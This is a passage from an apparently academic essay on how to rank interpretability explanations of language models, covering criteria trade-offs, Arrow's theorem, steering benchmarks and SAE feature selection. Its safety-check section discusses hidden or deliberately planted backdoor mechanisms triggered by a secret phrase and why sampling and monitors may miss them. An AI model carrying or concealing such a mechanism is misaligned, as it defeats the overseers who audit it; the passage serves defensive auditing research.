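| Equal weights, sparsity as 1 − share | 0.760 | **0.788** | 0.768 |
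| Equal weights, sparsity as −log₁₀(share)/2 | **0.763** | 0.713 | 0.655 |
| Weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, sparsity as 1 − share | 0.629 | 0.715 | **0.804** |
| Equal weights, generality tested twice, sparsity as 1 − share | 0.688 | 0.750 | **0.794** |

Both sparsity scales rank the circuits in the same order, but A leads B by 0.04 on the first scale and by 0.35 on the second. That difference is enough to change which circuit ranks first overall.

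The last row shows that equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on how many tests there are for each criterion. Here a benchmark tests generality twice, say on new sentence templates and on longer prompts, and each circuit gets the same score both times. Generality now makes up two fifths of the average, so C has the highest average even though the circuits haven't changed.

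### Kuhn's problem

Philosophers of science had already met this difficulty in judging scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn's 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn agrees that scientists should use all five, but points out that they can legitimately disagree about how to apply each one, and that the five often conflict.

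Kuhn considered accuracy the most nearly decisive criterion, but even accuracy seldom settles the choice between theories alone. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the changes in weight during chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely attempted to do, but only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist choosing by accuracy had to decide which area mattered more. Researchers face the same decision when one circuit is faithful on questions about the first box and another on questions about the eighth.

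Simplicity was ambiguous too. Copernicus's system took about as much work as Ptolemy's to predict a planet's position, but it needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, while Ptolemy's needed two. The size of a feature circuit is also ambiguous, because we can count either the nodes in the circuit or all the features in the dictionary they come from.

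Okasha (2011) observes in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that splitting an ambiguous criterion removes the ambiguity but adds to the weighting problem. For example, researchers could report the number of nodes and the dictionary size separately, but they would then have to decide how much each should count.

Kuhn concluded that there is no single correct procedure for choosing a theory. Two scientists can agree on the criteria and the evidence but weight the criteria differently, and so choose different theories without either being irrational. On this view there are many acceptable rules for choosing a theory, but Okasha asks whether there are any.

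### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine the preferences of individual voters into one ranking for society. He proved that no such rule can meet four reasonable-looking conditions when there are three or more options. Okasha points out that choosing a theory has the same structure if each criterion takes the place of a voter and ranks the theories from best to worst. Applied to explanations, the conditions are:

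- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the candidates.
- Weak Pareto: if one explanation is better than another on every criterion, the rule ranks it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two explanations depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no criterion always gets its way whenever it prefers one explanation to another.

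A majority vote among criteria can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the order of three circuits from best to worst is X, Y, Z on faithfulness, Y, Z, X on sparsity, and Z, X, Y on generality. X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so the result is a cycle. The vote also fails to rank circuits A, B and C, because every pair is tied at two criteria each.

Awarding points for rank avoids circles but breaks independence. If the best circuit on each criterion gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0, then A, B and C all total 4. Suppose we add a circuit D with a faithfulness of 0.70, 3% of the edges, a generality of 0.30 and a selectivity of 0.80. D is worse than A on every criterion, so nobody would choose it, but it comes between A and B on sparsity and selectivity. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A has 8 points, B and C have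 6 and D has 4. Adding D has broken the tie in A's favour. A leaderboard that averages ranks has the same flaw.

How much of this applies to explanations depends on which conditions are reasonable for them. Independence seems hard to give up, for the reason D illustrates. Weak Pareto is reasonable as long as the list of criteria includes everything important. There are also usually more than two candidates. For example, the threshold search by Bayat Makou and colleagues produces eleven circuits for one model.

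Unrestricted domain is the most disputed condition. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, describes an objection by the philosopher Michael Morreau. A voter could have had other preferences, but the simpler of two theories could not have been the more complex one. Morreau argues that a rule for choosing theories therefore doesn't need to handle every possible ranking, so Arrow's proof no longer applies. He accepts that accuracy is different, because the data could have favored the other theory.

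This objection works for a fixed set of circuits, because a circuit with 2,000 edges can't turn out to have 500. It is weaker for a benchmark that ranks discovery methods. One method may find the smaller circuit in one model and the larger circuit in another, so the benchmark's rule has to handle both orders. The 13-head circuit for IOI was both smaller and more faithful than the 26-head one, so the domain isn't restricted by a requirement that more faithful circuits be larger. Even if Morreau is right, his objection shows only that an acceptable rule may exist, which would still leave Kuhn's problem of having too many acceptable rules.

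Dominance meets all four conditions. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out because the theorem concerns complete rankings, and dominance leaves some pairs unranked. Asking only for the best candidate doesn't help much, since, as Okasha notes, similar impossibility results hold if the choices must meet some reasonable consistency requirements.

### From rankings to scores

The rules Arrow considered use only rankings, which don't show how much better one option is than another. The economist Amartya Sen showed that richer information makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and Okasha applies this idea to choosing between theories.

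One of his examples is the Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between equations that describe the same data. It scores each equation as

log-likelihood − k

where the log-likelihood measures how well the equation fits and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −20 and a parabola with three has −19.4. The line wins by −22 to −22.4. If the parabola's log-likelihood were −18.5, it would win by −21.5 to −22. In both cases the parabola fits better and the line is simpler, so a rule that saw only rankings would have to treat the two cases alike. The Akaike criterion can distinguish them because it uses the size of the difference.

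Besides numerical scores, Sen's result requires a way to compare them across criteria, for instance to judge whether a gain in faithfulness outweighs a loss in selectivity. Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, objected that scientific criteria rarely allow such comparisons. Okasha replied that it is enough to compare percentage changes, such as a 10% gain on one criterion with a 15% loss on another. We can do this if every score has a natural zero and is never negative, but he agreed that even this weaker comparison is often unavailable.

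Explanations meet these requirements only in part. The usual faithfulness ratio can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and above 1 a higher score is no longer better. Wu and Barez's measure avoids both problems. Scores from different studies are harder to compare, because they depend on what each study substitutes for the rest of the network. Generality and selectivity have no agreed unit, and ratings of how well people can understand explanations may only give their order, not how far apart they are.

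Even where percentages make sense, they don't determine which explanation is best. A natural rule is to multiply the scores, since changing the unit of one score then leaves the ranking unchanged. Multiplying faithfulness, generality and selectivity and dividing by the share of edges kept gives 27.2 for A, 7.6 for B and 1.7 for C, so A ranks first. Multiplying by the share of edges *removed* instead gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.28, so B ranks first. Both shares have a natural zero, so ratios make sense for either, but going from 5% of the edges to 1% cuts the share kept fivefold while raising the share removed by only 4%.

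So using scores makes a consistent ranking possible, but it brings back Kuhn's problem that there are many acceptable rules and no single correct one. Okasha finds the same for scientific theories, where many rules meet Arrow's conditions once scores are comparable. All four averages of A, B and C meet those conditions if we fix the scales and weights in advance, but each of the three circuits ranks first under at least one average.

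Statisticians have arguments for penalizing each parameter in a model by exactly one unit of log-likelihood. A similar argument for circuits would have to establish how much gain in faithfulness justifies adding an edge, and the definitions of the four criteria don't specify that amount.

### Putting faithfulness first

Perhaps the criteria shouldn't be traded against each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls faithfulness "the non-negotiable scientific requirement". An explanation that doesn't follow the model's computation is wrong, however short or easy to read it is.

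The strictest way to prioritize faithfulness is to rank explanations by it and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha calls this a serial dictatorship. It violates Arrow's non-dictatorship condition but satisfies the other three and produces a complete ranking. Okasha objects to using it for scientific theories because someone still has to decide the order in which the remaining criteria break ties, and because the theory that best fits noisy data has often fitted the noise.

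For neural networks, the rule has an even simpler problem. Faithfulness scores are rarely exactly equal, so the tie-breakers hardly ever apply. The rule ranks C above B, but it ranks the full network first, with a perfect score of 1, even though the full network explains nothing.

Treating small differences in faithfulness as ties brings back circular rankings, though it seems a sensible fix because faithfulness scores vary with the choice of test prompts. Suppose three circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 and keep 2%, 5% and 10% of the edges, and differences of up to 0.05 count as ties. The 0.90 circuit beats the 0.94 circuit because they tie on faithfulness and it is smaller. The 0.94 circuit beats the 0.98 circuit for the same reason. But the 0.98 circuit beats the 0.90 circuit because a difference of 0.08 is not a tie.

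A fixed pass mark avoids this problem. Punzo and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Among the invented circuits, that rule selects B, but a pass mark of 75% would select A and one of 95% would select C. The result therefore depends on the pass mark, as it depended on the weights in the averages. The rule also gives no credit for faithfulness above the mark, and it leaves out generality and selectivity.

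Zhao doesn't propose faithfulness as a complete ranking either. In the book, Zhao argues that an explanation must be faithful, legible to people and broad enough to hold on new examples, and that no two of these are enough. A faithful circuit may be too large to understand, or may work on one part of a benchmark and fail elsewhere. Faithfulness is therefore a requirement for every explanation, but it doesn't determine how to choose among the faithful ones.

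It is also unclear which kind of faithfulness should take priority. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires it to go through the same steps. The paper defines an explanation as explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the model's.

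This second kind of faithfulness is closer to what people want from a mechanism. An explanation that reaches the right answer by the wrong route could score well on the first kind and badly on this one. But to measure how well an explanation matches the network, researchers have to choose a measure of distance and a way to combine the layers. If one explanation is more accurate in the early layers and another in the late ones, they again have to decide which layers matter more. The full network matches itself perfectly at every layer, so this kind of faithfulness needs a limit on the explanation's size as well.

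### Description length

Another approach is to find one quantity that combines several criteria. Description length is the most developed candidate. A good explanation should be short, and it should predict the model's behaviour well, so that little of the behaviour is left to record. We can measure the explanation and this remaining record in bits and add the two lengths.

*Evaluating Explanations* contains a score of this kind:

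hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. The framework calls an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would improve its score, which combines these two quantities. Many different explanations can pass this test because it compares each one only with slight variations of itself. We could still rank them by the score itself.

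If explanations are ranked by their length in bits plus the bits of log-probability they lose across all prompts, with lower totals better, the ranking depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a short explanation takes 1,000 bits to write down and loses 0.5 bits per prompt, while a long one takes 4,000 bits and loses 0.2 per prompt. On 5,000 prompts the short explanation ranks higher, with a total of 3,500 bits against 5,000. On 20,000 prompts the long one ranks higher, with 8,000 bits against 11,000. They tie at 10,000 prompts.

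In most sciences, it is a strength that more data justify a more detailed theory, because nature limits how much data there is. But a researcher who studies a language model can generate any number of prompts from a few templates. The number of prompts then determines how heavily faithfulness counts, and with enough prompts the score will favour any explanation that fits even slightly better, however long it is.

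The length also depends on what the reader already knows, because the framework doesn't count the background theory as part of the description. A circuit of a hundred SAE features has a short description if the SAE's dictionary belongs to the background theory, but if the dictionary is part of the explanation, the description has to include hundreds of millions of weights.

Nor is length in bits the only kind of simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures, which can rank explanations differently:

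- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is its description length.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

A circuit of 100 edges in a regular pattern has more entities than a circuit of 50 scattered edges, but a shorter program may generate it.

Description length can still be a better measure of *sparsity* than the number of active features. The paper reports that an earlier study by Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to minimise description length, which discouraged them from splitting one feature into several and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size. But description length does not account for selectivity, because bits counted on IOI prompts don't measure what else the same heads do.

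### Compact proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, as the most promising approach. Researchers use an explanation to write a program that proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. An explanation that captures how the model gets its answers lets the program take shortcuts and still guarantee a high accuracy, while shortcuts based on a wrong explanation give a weak bound.

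A good proof is tight, meaning that the accuracy it guarantees is close to the true accuracy, and compact, meaning that checking it takes little computation. These goals conflict. For example, a network that adds two numbers modulo 59 has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy without using any explanation. This proof is perfectly tight, but it takes as much computation as any reasonable proof would. A useful explanation allows a more compact proof, though usually a less tight one.

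The method is attractive because a proof can't make an explanation look better than it is, as a badly chosen test can. But the method still gives two numbers, and the paper describes progress as pushing out the Pareto frontier between them, so even in principle the method doesn't provide a single ranking.

The two numbers also leave things out. The proof covers only one distribution of inputs and none of the network's other behaviours. Explaining the model's mistakes doesn't raise a lower bound on its accuracy. A person may not be able to follow a proof that a computer can check quickly. In practice, nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

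### A longer list of virtues

Instead of looking for one measure, *Evaluating Explanations* collects more than a dozen virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Some of them have no counterpart among the four criteria. Co-explanation, for example, is how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than it predicts each one alone:

CoEx(E) = log P(all observations | E) − Σ log P(each observation | E)

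Suppose that, under an explanation, two attention heads are either both active or both inactive, with equal probability. The explanation predicts each head alone no better than a coin toss. But it assigns the observation "both active" a probability of 1/2, whereas treating the heads as independent coin tosses would give 1/4. Its co-explanation is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit.

The longer list can even reverse which explanation is preferred. Under the framework, an explanation is better if it uses the same parts for many tasks, and its criticism of circuit research is that circuits for related tasks get no credit for sharing components. But a head that serves many tasks is a poor target for someone who wants to change only one of them, so a circuit built on widely shared heads does better by the framework's standard and worse on selectivity.

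The framework grades four families of methods, including SAEs, circuits and compact proofs, as taking each virtue into account well, moderately or poorly. It marks which virtues matter most but doesn't combine the grades into a total score.

Grades like these may offer another way around Arrow's theorem. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging theories in shared terms, so that "good" on one criterion is comparable with "good" on another. Boyer Kassem (2026) continues this discussion in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, using similar grades. Shared grades suit interpretability fairly well, because researchers can often tell a general explanation from a narrow one without relying on small differences in scores. But someone still has to decide where each grade begins. Circuit A gets the top grade for faithfulness if the threshold is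 0.80, but not if it is 0.85.

### What benchmarks rank

Benchmark designers have to settle these questions to produce a table of results, whether or not they discuss them. The MIB benchmark scores circuits on faithfulness and sparsity but not on generality or selectivity, so the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding would do very well on such a test.

Even on two criteria, MIB gives two rankings, because one of its scores rewards circuits for exceeding the full model's faithfulness of 1 and the other penalises them for it. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size and another's have 0.9. The first method ranks higher on area under the curve (1.3 against 0.9), but the second ranks higher on distance from the full model (0.1 against 0.3, where smaller is better).

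Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also can't be ranked on a single measure. Zhao separates measures of representation, such as reconstruction error and the number of active features, from tests of how the features affect the model's behaviour. A stronger penalty on active features may make each feature look cleaner but lose information the model needs. An SAE with the wrong features can also have a lower reconstruction error than one with the right features, as happened in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model.

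Two benchmarks for the same property, such as faithfulness, may rank the same methods differently without either being wrong, because they may use different formulas. Subhash and colleagues found that papers on explainable machine learning use the same name for different formulas. They also found that the same formula goes by different names, so what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity.

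### Comparisons that don't depend on weights

Dominance depends only on how explanations rank on each criterion, so it doesn't change with the scale chosen for sparsity or the positive weights given to the criteria. Circuit D was worse than A on all four criteria, so no weighted average can put it ahead. Researchers can therefore discard dominated explanations before discussing which criteria matter most.

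Some changes also improve an explanation on one criterion without obviously making it worse on the others. On the copying task, ACDC's circuits were far more accurate than the gradient-based method's circuits of the same size. The arithmetic circuit in the mixture experiment probably had unnecessary edges, and removing them would make it sparser and perhaps more selective. Neither experiment measured all four criteria, so we don't yet know whether these changes improve all of them at once.

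Rejecting an explanation as dominated can be a mistake for two reasons. Scores are noisy, so a circuit that trails by two points of faithfulness may not be worse. The list of criteria may also be too short. On faithfulness and size alone, the 13-head circuit for IOI dominates the 26-head circuit, but neither dominates the other if completeness also counts.

For explanations that don't dominate one another, researchers can at least work out which weights would favour each. Take the invented circuits with sparsity as 1 − share, give generality a weight of g, and divide the rest equally among the other three criteria. The averages are then

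- A: 0.88 − 0.48g
- B: 0.85 − 0.25g
- C: 0.72 + 0.18g

A ranks first if generality gets less than about 13% of the weight, B ranks first between 13% and 30%, and C ranks first above that. Two researchers who disagree about whether A or C is better can now see that they disagree about how much generality matters, and both may be right if they want the explanation for different purposes.

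## Which criterion should count most for which purpose?

Someone who wants to know why a model gives an answer needs different things from an explanation than someone who wants to change that answer. Mueller and colleagues distinguish three goals: explaining a behaviour, verifying a hypothesis about its mechanism, and locating parts of the model to edit. Checking a model for safety deserves separate treatment because a single missed mechanism can matter more than anything the explanation gets right.

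The survey lists criteria for each goal but doesn't say which of them researchers can give up. One way to decide is to ask whether an explanation that scores badly on a criterion could still serve its purpose. If it couldn't, the criterion is a minimum requirement for that purpose. By this test, the four purposes have quite different minimum requirements.

| Purpose | Minimum requirements | Room for trade-offs |
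|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour | Faithfulness on individual prompts, understandability | Size, selectivity, and generality if the claim is narrow |
| Verify a hypothesis | Counterfactual faithfulness, a simple alignment map | Understandability of the parts, range of prompts |
| Edit or steer | Effect on the target, selectivity, generality | Understandability, faithfulness to the model's usual mechanism |
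| Check for safety | Faithfulness in the worst case, completeness, generality | Size, selectivity |

### Explaining a behaviour

Human understandability, the survey's fifth criterion, matters most here because an explanation that nobody can follow explains nothing. But an unfaithful explanation that is easy to follow is worse, since people will believe it.

The survey gives the example of a model that refuses a request. It may refuse because it has recognised the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. Both explanations are short and readable, and they predict the same refusals on a test set where every toxic request mentions that group. They make different predictions for a harmless question that mentions the group, so the researcher needs to test the model on such prompts before choosing between them.

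Size matters less once people can follow the explanation. Cutting a circuit from 5,000 edges to 2,500 hardly helps a reader, and cutting one from 20 to 10 helps only if the removed edges had little effect. An explanation can be less general if its claim is narrowed to match, for example to "in sentences with two names". Low selectivity is acceptable when the model actually uses the same heads for several tasks.

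### Verifying a hypothesis

A researcher who already has an algorithm in mind wants to know whether the network uses it. Ordinary faithfulness can't answer this, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. The survey replaces it with counterfactual faithfulness, which is whether the behaviour changes *as the hypothesis predicts* when researchers intervene on a specific part of the mechanism. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which the survey credits to a 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues:

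IIA = pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer / all pairs tested

Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by first computing s = a + b and then adding c. The test uses a base prompt, such as 2 + 3 + 4, and a source prompt, such as 1 + 6 + 5.

1. Run the algorithm on the source prompt. This gives s = 7.
2. Run the algorithm on the base prompt with s set to 7. It answers 7 + 4 = 11.
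3. Run the network on the base prompt, but patch in the source activations at the place where s is supposed to be.
4. Check whether the network also answers 11, then repeat with many other pairs.

If the network still answers 9, that place probably doesn't hold s. If it answers 12, the source prompt's total, the patch has carried over more than s. A rival hypothesis is that the network first computes t = b + c. If so, patching the place that holds t should give 2 + 11 = 13.

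Sparsity serves a different purpose here than in an explanation for readers. Almost any algorithm can pass if the alignment map is flexible enough, so the survey requires the smallest set of components, or the subspace of lowest rank, that fits the hypothesis. A simple map is therefore a minimum requirement, but the neurons themselves don't need to be readable, because people already understand the hypothesis.

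The two prompts in a pair must also differ in s, or an intervention that does nothing would pass. If the network gets only 80% of sums right, even a correct hypothesis may not score much above 0.80, because the network can still make mistakes after a patch.

### Editing a fact

For editing, the survey ranks candidates first by performance on the downstream task and then, if they perform about equally well, by sparsity and generality. According to the survey, fine-tuning every parameter could make an edit more effective, but it risks unintended side effects. On this account, researchers don't need to test faithfulness separately, because a change in behaviour after the edit trivially satisfies it.

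That last point holds only in a weak sense. A successful edit shows that changing a part *can* change the behaviour, but the model may normally produce the behaviour in a different part. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed that this happens with stored facts.

Hase and colleagues examined causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in. Researchers add noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations in one place and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing facts in a model, rely on causal tracing to decide where to edit. But Hase and colleagues could also change facts by editing weights in other places, and the tracing results gave no insight into which MLP layer was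 best to edit.

The two results are compatible because tracing searches for the activations that carry the old answer, while an edit only has to make the new answer score higher than the old one. A layer that contributes little to the old answer may still be able to add a strong signal for the new one.

Many studies had used successful edits to confirm that they had located a behaviour correctly. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where localisation is stronger, that the change requires editing this component, or that this component is the best one to edit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, still arranges practical work as a pipeline from diagnosis to intervention. This is reasonable as long as researchers compare the located component with others when they intervene.

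### Detecting a concept and steering with it

The ranking of methods can change with the task, even when the concepts, model and layers stay the same. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods on detecting whether a text contains a concept and on steering a model to write about it. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method intervenes on its activations. Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

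score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. An answer that repeats "bridge" forty times might get 2 for the concept but 0 for fluency, so it would score 0. The instruction and fluency ratings therefore serve as a rough test of side effects, although they don't cover the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

The table gives average scores for seven methods. Detection is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

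| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean, the mean with the concept minus the mean without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best separates labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
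| Steering vector trained on example answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |

ReFT-r1 steers more than three times as well as SAE features, and DiffMean, which takes only a subtraction, also steers better than they do. But the linear probe, which is also supervised and is among the best detectors, steers worse than SAE features, so supervision alone doesn't make a direction good for steering.

The two SAE rows are the clearest case. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to pick a better feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 while steering fell slightly. Selecting features this way is therefore better for building a monitor but doesn't help with steering.

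Poor labels may partly explain the low steering scores. Most labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) adds that the benchmark assumes a fixed list of concepts, whereas unsupervised methods find their own features. The fixed list matters less for the SAEs, because it came from their own feature labels.

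### Choosing features by their effects

Later work suggests that AxBench underrated SAEs because it steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model write certain words, and they find that few features do both.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly. A feature in a later layer promotes "hair" but scores 0 on a measure of how well its inputs match that word. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

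They find features of the second kind by amplifying each feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and checking whether the words associated with it become likely. Computing this output score takes one run of the model per feature. The table compares steering scores on AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2-9B before and after they removed features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
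|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter explains most of the improvement at layer 20, but at layer 31 about three quarters of the improvement appeared before any filtering, so the new set-up must have mattered too. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features scored badly, while LoRA and prompting were tested on every concept. The filter is useful to someone who can choose among many features, but less useful for steering one particular concept.

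In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) narrowed the gap by relabelling the features. Using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, they matched each feature with the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to the posts in which it was active. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a low threshold on the output score. On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still worse than prompting.

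Their concepts and layers differ from those of AxBench, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Prompting also did better with the new labels, perhaps because the concepts were simpler. Very sparse SAEs had no clear advantage over less sparse ones, which suggests sparsity matters little for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

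They were surprised that features chosen by their activations had such strong effects, and that the output score added only a little. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that this can't be counted on, because ordinary prompts show only how the output responds to the ways activations normally vary. Suppose the activations on all available prompts have the form (x, 0). Two models whose outputs are x and x + 5y then behave identically on every prompt, so no statistic computed from the prompts can tell them apart. But adding 1 to the second coordinate leaves the first model's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5.

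A researcher with access to the weights can get the missing information from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activations in any direction. Guo and colleagues predict an intervention's effect by multiplying the change it makes to the activations by this gradient and averaging over prompts. They compared these predictions on 11 tasks and four models with those of a regression that relates a feature's activation to the model's output.

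In single-feature ablations, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and the regression in 17 to 35%. The regression did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as an error. It used activations only from the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature active only earlier in the prompt.

Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the change to the activations was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates how such a ranking can misjudge a feature's effect on the output but doesn't measure how often this happens.

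Features selected by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those selected by correlation. In three of the four models, they did better than features selected by the more elaborate activation-based method from the Turkish example. They may still not be selective, because a feature with a large effect on the target may affect much else. Gradient predictions became unreliable for strong interventions. At five times a feature's maximum activation, most predictions were off by more than half.

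The results of the two 2026 studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Jørgensen and Hansen asked whether a whole text takes up a topic, and a feature active through much of a post about baseball is a natural candidate for producing that effect. Guo and colleagues measured the probability of one specific answer. Either way, anyone who plans to intervene should test the intervention itself, at the strength they intend to use.

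### Checking a model for safety

The purpose of a safety check is often to find out whether a model contains a mechanism that nobody has seen operate. An explanation that covers 99.99% of prompts could be useless for this purpose, even if it is excellent for teaching people how the model works.

Suppose a hidden mechanism makes the model misbehave on one prompt in 10,000. A circuit that leaves the mechanism out can still have nearly perfect average faithfulness. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including at least one on which the circuit fails, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. If someone planted the mechanism so that only a secret phrase triggers it, random sampling may never find it.

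Worst-case faithfulness and completeness therefore matter more than a good average. Researchers need to search for inputs on which the explanation fails, as Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that exposed gaps in their IOI circuit. The explanation should also include backup components, even if they do nothing on ordinary prompts. A longer explanation is acceptable, particularly if software can check it.

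A monitor can be somewhat less selective, because an occasional false alarm is better than a missed danger. But when danger is rare, most alarms can be false. If half of all texts are dangerous, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts is right in 95% of its alarms. If only 1% are dangerous, the same detector produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 texts. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated their detection test with about 1% positive examples. The ranking of the methods changed little, and SAEs did poorly in both versions.

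No current method can guarantee that a dangerous mechanism is absent. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call this problem largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. A safety explanation can give much stronger evidence that a known mechanism exists than that no others do.

### Is a useful explanation a true one?

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call a study actionable if its findings guide decisions with a goal outside interpretability, such as fixing a fault or deciding when to trust an answer. They grade actionability by how concretely a study describes the action and how well it tests the action's benefits.

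For work that changes a model's outputs, they propose four tests:

- The method beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and not just other interpretability methods.
- Interventions on the named components have the predicted effects.
- The finding holds across seeds, inputs, architectures and model sizes.
- The intervention leaves unrelated behaviour intact, and the named component explains the behaviour better than alternatives do.

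The last three correspond roughly to faithfulness, generality and selectivity. Sparsity isn't on the list, and the comparison with ordinary alternatives is new. For explanations that help people use a model, the paper's criteria are instead whether people make better decisions, whether they understand the explanation and whether it remains stable under small changes. For regulators, the criterion is whether the explanation makes audits and other controls feasible.

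Orgad and colleagues also argue that practical applications provide evidence that a finding reflects genuine model behaviour. But an intervention can work without a correct explanation behind it. Hase and colleagues could edit facts in places where causal tracing had not located them, and prompting did best on AxBench's steering test without any account of the model's internals. A finding that fails in practice isn't necessarily wrong, either. The linear probes found directions that reliably indicate a concept but steer the model badly.

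A success is stronger evidence for an explanation the less likely it would have been if the explanation were wrong. Suppose editing a fact works 95% of the time in a layer that stores it and 90% of the time in other layers. A successful edit then multiplies the odds that the researcher has found the right layer by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If edits to other layers worked only 10% of the time, the same success would multiply the odds by 9.5. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes that few people would have guessed otherwise, so those mistakes are strong evidence for the circuit.

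Controls are necessary for the same reason. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score on them is weak evidence that training has found the features the model uses.

Some researchers reject practical usefulness as the standard. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who argues for curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which methods will become useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value and don't demand an immediate application from every study. Their proposal works best as an additional test for studies that claim a practical benefit. Beating a prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a study has correctly described how a model works.

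### What a study should report

A study can't optimise an explanation for every purpose, but it can give readers enough information to judge the explanation for their own. Six things would cover most needs:

- **The purpose.** Say whether the aim was to explain, test, edit or check for safety, and which scores guided the choice of the final explanation.
- **The size curve.** Give faithfulness at many sizes and state what counts as one unit. Someone who wants to read the circuit and someone who wants to run software on it will choose different points.
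- **The ablation.** State what replaced the rest of the network, which prompts the replacement values came from, and whether the test kept only the selected edges. A second kind of ablation shows how far the score depends on the first.
- **The spread across inputs.** Report the median, the worst few per cent and some of the prompts on which the explanation fails, as well as the average.
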